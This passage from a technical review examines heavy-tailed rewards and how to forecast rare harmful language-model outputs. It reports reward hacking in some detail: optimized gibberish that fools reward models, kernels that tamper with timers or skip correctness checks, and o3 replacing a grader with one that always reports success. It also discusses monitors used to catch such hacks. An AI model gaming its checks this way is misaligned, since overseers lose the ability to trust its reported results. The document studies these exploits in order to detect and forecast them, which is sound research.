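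The effect was not general. Results with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model kept improving up to N = 256 without the question, and no reward model showed a clear decline on grade-school problems in either format. Still, with the same answers and the same reward model, the upper tail could be good or bad depending on how the software presented the text, so a tail measured in one format may not describe another.

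### High scores for meaningless text

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show how much higher optimized outputs can score than ordinary ones. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, built on Llama, that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained language models to find high-scoring text, whether or not it made sense. The results were obvious nonsense, made up of repeated fragments of code and words from several languages.

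They compared these outputs with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts, using two versions of the method and eight outputs per prompt. They repeated the test on a second Skywork model, built on Qwen.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
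| Optimized nonsense, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized nonsense, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. Random sampling would almost never produce the high-scoring nonsense. The trained models produced it reliably, since nearly all their outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

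Even so, the result does not prove that the scores are heavy-tailed, because there are so many possible texts that a search can find enormous scores even in a light tail. For a given prompt, the Llama-based model's scores for random strings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, judging by the average gap between the highest and lowest of eight, so a score of 43.8 is more than 70 standard deviations above their mean. But with about 128,000 possible tokens in each of 2,048 positions, there are around 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ possible strings. If their scores were perfectly Gaussian, the highest would be about 220 standard deviations above the mean.

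A high score found by search is little evidence of whether a KL penalty would help, because that depends on how improbable such scores are under the base policy. If the tail were Gaussian, raising the average score by 70 standard deviations would take at least 2,450 nats of KL divergence, and an ordinary penalty would prevent it. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their method deliberately moved the text away from natural language, which ordinary training does not do.

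An experiment in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* is closer to ordinary training because its search for meaningless text used a KL penalty. The paper describes open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but during the search the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's.

Which evidence is most relevant depends on the optimizer. Best-of-N only selects among the base policy's own outputs, so the right evidence is a large sample of those outputs. The measurements so far are fairly reassuring at moderate N, except on code. For a long RL run, the nonsense results are a better guide to how wrong a reward model can be, though they don't show how likely training is to reach such errors.

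### Program speed-ups

Scores from reward models rarely exceed a few tens, but some rewards have no built-in upper limit. One example is the speed of a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The score is usually the running time of a standard version divided by the running time of the new one. The hardware limits how fast a kernel can actually run, but a program that causes a false timer reading close to zero can get an almost unlimited score.

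Such a score can easily be heavy-tailed. Suppose exploits produce measured times spread evenly between zero and one millisecond. The chance that the speed-up exceeds x is then proportional to 1/x at large x, which is a power law with tail index ξ = 1 and an infinite mean. In practice, the timer's resolution limits the measured speed-up, but this limit can be far above any speed-up achieved without an exploit.

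Sakana AI reported in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of 250 kernel tasks, by a median factor of 1.52. For a few operations it reported factors of 50 or more, over 30 times the median. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter, an outside user then found that some of the kernels were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI confirmed this and apologized in a statement included in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

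The same problem arises during training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used RL to optimize kernels and found that 82 of 250 programs exploited a timer that covered only one of the processor's work queues and so missed work in the others. The apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. If that figure is a plain average and the other 168 programs were twice as fast as the standard versions, the exploits must have appeared about 51 times as fast, and each would have added as much to the average as about 25 of the other programs.

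*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes an even more extreme case. OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. Its program instead retrieved the correct answer that the grader had already computed and disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR points out that its evaluations do not train the models, so this behaviour is only indirect evidence of what earned reward in training.

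Extreme scores can also help evaluators find exploits. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores. To check this method, METR also had an AI monitor read runs of an earlier Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking. The score check found one more that the monitor missed, and the monitor found two that the score check missed, so some exploits fail or produce unremarkable scores.

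More recent evidence supports this. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, rejected 589 submissions by AI agents (14.5 percent of the total) as exploits. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was computing at lower precision than the task required, which usually gives only a moderate speed-up. Another 134 submissions tampered with the timing functions and 100 hid work from the timer, and both methods can produce almost any speed-up.

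*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit from its training runs. In several, the code calls the standard version and adds a custom kernel that does nothing useful, to satisfy the instruction to write one. This code should be no faster than the standard version, so removing extreme scores would not catch it.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, recommends checking whether a claimed speed-up is physically plausible. Hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, so any result beyond that limit must be an error or an exploit. Reward models have no equivalent check, because nobody knows the highest score a genuinely good response could earn.

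### Pass-or-fail rewards

A reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail has no tail, so an exploit can earn no more than an honest solution that passes. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it is no more likely to choose a given successful exploit than a given honest solution that passes. But if the reward is a speed-up and every exploit beats every honest result, best-of-N returns an exploit whenever it draws one, even if exploits are rare.

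| N | Exploit selected, speed-up reward | Pass-or-fail, 20% of attempts honestly succeed | Pass-or-fail, 0.01% honestly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.5% | 91% |

Removing the tail almost eliminates the problem on tasks that the policy can often solve, but makes little difference on very hard tasks because almost every pass is an exploit. *Kevin* (2025) observed this when training small models to write kernels. When the model could not write a correct kernel, programs that copied or called the standard version were likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, and standardizing rewards within each group reinforced them strongly. The remedies, neither of which capped the reward, were a more capable starting model and stricter checks that gave such programs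 zero reward.

Pass-or-fail graders are also often easy to exploit. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents use a computer's command line. Given only the task description, leading AI models could exploit the graders of 323 tasks, or 16 percent. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the function that judged its programs with one that always reported success.

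Turning an unbounded measure into a pass mark doesn't prevent exploits either. In the GSO benchmark, AI models try to speed up real software. An attempt passes if the program still works correctly and achieves at least 95 percent of a human expert's speed-up (Shetty and Jain, 2025). Going further earns no extra credit. Yet *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that 30 percent of solutions were exploits on average, and that 18 percent of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

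On HCAST, a set of software tasks with scores capped at 1 and often pass-or-fail, METR detected hacking by o3 in 0.7 percent of runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high. The cap may not explain the difference. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, and also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that the software around the model differed.

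Small changes in how evaluators treat exploits can greatly change results based on pass-or-fail tasks. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted exploits as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

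A passing exploit gets the same score as an honest pass, so evaluators can't find it by looking for outliers. For HCAST, METR had another AI model read the outputs and flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed.

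## Forecasting rare and worst-case outputs from the tail

Tail methods can also forecast how often a deployed model will produce very bad outputs. Developers test a model on far fewer prompts than its users will send, so its worst failures may never appear in testing.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds no failures. Even if later prompts come from the same distribution, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. That allows up to 3,000 failures in the next million prompts.

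| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 prompts show no failure | Expected failures in 1,000,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

A test that finds no failures also can't show whether safety training helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand responses from either the original or the trained model typically contained no failures, and it took a few hundred thousand responses to tell the two failure rates apart.

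Most tests also take only one response per prompt, which hides a lot of risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of them when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them.

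### Forecasting from each prompt's probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on these small probabilities. The elicitation probability of a prompt, p, is the chance that a random response to it shows some specified behaviour. It measures how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in the test. The method has four steps:

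1. Estimate p for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then a p of at least 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000, 0.1 for one in 100,000 and 0.32 for one in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly miss the behaviour, but a deployment of a million prompts would contain, on average, one that elicits it at least 32%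 of the time.

The main tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the straight-line forecasts with a baseline that fits a Gaussian to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

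| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72 percent were within a factor of 10, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The straight line underestimated 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the Gaussian.

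Another experiment measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose actions such as seeking power in two-choice questions, under 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when forecasts matter most.

The longest of these forecasts covered deployments 900 times the size of the test, or just under three tenfold increases. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six, though Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes.

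### When the straight line fails

The method assumes that ψ has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, and partly because the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel shape. But the maxima of Gaussian and log-normal scores also approach that shape, and the tails of those scores are not exponential over long ranges.

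A line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values of a standard Gaussian score predicts a one-in-a-million value of 5.4, but the true value is 4.8. For a log-normal score, the same method predicts 57, but the true value is 116. The line therefore overestimates extreme scores when the tail of ψ is lighter than exponential, which causes false alarms, and underestimates them when the tail is heavier, which causes false reassurance.

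A perfectly straight tail does not make the forecast reliable if the test contains none of the riskiest kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. The test scores then describe only the ordinary prompts, and no formula can use them to forecast the scores of the missing kind.

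Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on about 86,000 real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

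These forecasts used only 44 test prompts each, fewer than half as many as in the smallest tests by Jones and colleagues. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, forecasts were slightly too high on average for a similar offensive-word score and for three of the four other scores examined, which included toxicity and response length. Forecasts can therefore be too low, especially when they are based on small tests, but they are not consistently so.

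Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest risk scores follow the line, instead of changing the formula. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error about threefold. Earlier runs on those prompts had seemed to work far better, but the models' replies had collapsed into strings of asterisks. A risk score used for training is a proxy, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

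### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecast requires accurate elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling needs many responses to estimate small ones. With 500 responses, a failure of probability 10⁻⁴ has a 95 percent chance of not appearing. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful responses become common, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain response, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

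Reichherzer and colleagues' ALE method reverses the effect of safety training on each token's probability, and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. It then measures the altered model's failure rate, estimates how quickly that rate changes with the strength of the reversal, and extrapolates back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates as low as about 10⁻⁵. ALE extrapolates from an altered model to the real one on a given prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few prompts to many.

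Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen prompts, and report good agreement. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and randomly assigned 30 percent of the prompts to the test set and the rest to the deployment set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same requests, so the result supports the probability estimates more than it supports long-range forecasts.

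### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called tail value-at-risk, is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. If a developer tests 5,000 responses, the CVaR at 10 percent is the average score of the worst 500. This summarizes the worst sampled responses and requires no assumption about responses worse than those observed.

CVaR is the average score among a chosen fraction of the worst outputs, while the tail index ξ describes how slowly the probability of more extreme scores falls. Doubling every harm score doubles CVaR but leaves ξ unchanged. Two distributions can also have the same CVaR but different values of ξ. For example, an exponential harm score with mean 1 has a CVaR of 3.3 at 10 percent, and so does a suitably shifted and scaled Pareto score with exponent 3 and the same mean. The score exceeded by one output in a million is 14 for the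 exponential and 132 for the Pareto. Zhou tested toxicity scores and found no reliable difference of this kind.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranks models by the average scores of their worst outputs. One model dominates another if its average is at least as high for every fraction of worst outputs, from the lowest-scoring few to the whole distribution. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the dominant model. Models rarely dominate each other completely, so the ranking is based on how far each pair departs from dominance.

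The study compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality measures. Flan-T5 ranked close to last when risk was taken into account, but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic. Win rate measures how often a model beats the others, but not how badly it loses. A model that is slightly better on 90 percent of prompts and disastrous on the rest still has a 90 percent win rate.

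Accounting for the tail made little difference in a comparison of five models' toxicity, where ranking by the average of the worst outputs mostly agreed with ranking by ordinary quantiles. The method can also understate how bad an extreme output is, because it converts each measure to a rank among all the models' outputs before combining the measures. An output 1,000 times worse than the next worst therefore counts as only one rank lower.

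### Reinforcement learning that limits extreme costs

Some RL methods maximize reward while keeping a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. The usual constraint applies to the average cost, so many individual runs can exceed the limit. If costs are exponentially distributed with an average of 24 and the limit is 25, then 35 percent of runs exceed it.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) constrain a high quantile of the cost instead. During training, their method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed their average. It adds a high quantile of this distribution to the average cost and keeps the total below the limit. It also replays extreme experiences more often and reuses reweighted data from earlier policies to steady the fit.

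In simulated navigation and robot-movement tasks, the method kept costs within the limit once it had found a safe policy, and its rewards were close to those of a standard method that constrains average cost. The standard method exceeded the limit in one navigation task, and a method that models costs as Gaussian exceeded it in two tasks. The published training curves show average costs, so individual runs of the method may have exceeded the limit.

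It is also unclear what the tail fit contributes. The theory behind the generalized Pareto distribution applies to high thresholds, but the threshold here is the average cost, which lies in the middle of the distribution. The method worked with as few as 20 samples in the fit, and with 10 in one task. With 20 samples, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2 even when ξ is near zero. The fit may therefore work mainly as a safety margin that adapts during training. A fixed margin also kept costs within the limit, but it reduced the reward.

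Other methods minimize the CVaR of the losses directly. If a fraction c of losses exceeds a threshold u, the generalized Pareto formula for the average of the worst fraction q is

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + ((c/q)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose 5 percent of losses exceed the threshold, σ is 1, and we want the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses. That average is 4.9 above the threshold as ξ approaches 0, 26 above it when ξ = 0.5, and 375 above it when ξ = 0.9. When ξ is 1 or more, the true average is infinite, so CVaR cannot rank policies with such tails.

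*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this formula to train neural networks. An earlier version by Davar, Godin and Garrido adjusted one parameter at a time to see how the estimate changed, which is impractical for a large network. The new version calculates all the changes at once. In a financial hedging task, it performed much like training on the ordinary sample CVaR under normal conditions, and lost less in extreme scenarios.

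The method estimates ξ as ½(1 − m²/s²), where m and s² are the mean and variance of the excesses. This estimate is always below ½, so if the true ξ is 0.8, or even 1.2, the formula still returns a finite and possibly far too low CVaR. The method therefore suits moderately heavy tails, and the developer has to rule out heavier ones another way.

### Extrapolation and distribution shift

Jones and colleagues studied only how to forecast further into the tail of one distribution. This is a statistical problem, and more prompts, better probability estimates and checks on held-out data all help. If the distribution changes, however, even perfect knowledge of the old tail may be little help in predicting the new one.

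Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a forecast can fail even when the KL divergence between test and deployment is small. Suppose risk scores in the test are exponential with mean 1, so one prompt in a million scores above 13.8. In deployment, two prompts in a million are of a new kind and score at least 33.8. The KL divergence is less than 0.0001 nats, yet the one-in-a-million score has risen by at least 20 points. As with policies, a cap on probability ratios is more useful, though it is hard to justify in advance. If high scores are at most 10 times as common in deployment as in the test, a forecast for ten million test-like prompts covers a deployment of one million.

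Shift can come from several sources:

- **Training.** Each update to the model can change the elicitation probability of every prompt, so the developer has to measure them again.
- **New users.** In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts from the mildest family of prompts and tested them on the other families. The typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Fine-tuning the model on the same split largely fixed this, but it required samples of the new prompts.
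- **Deliberate search.** Someone who draws more prompts from the same distribution only makes the deployment larger, which the forecast allows for. Someone who improves each prompt using earlier results can reach prompts that the test distribution would practically never produce.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request shifted the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack.

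Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on users' prompts during deployment. This would track gradual changes in use, but a new attack could succeed before enough examples of it were in the data.
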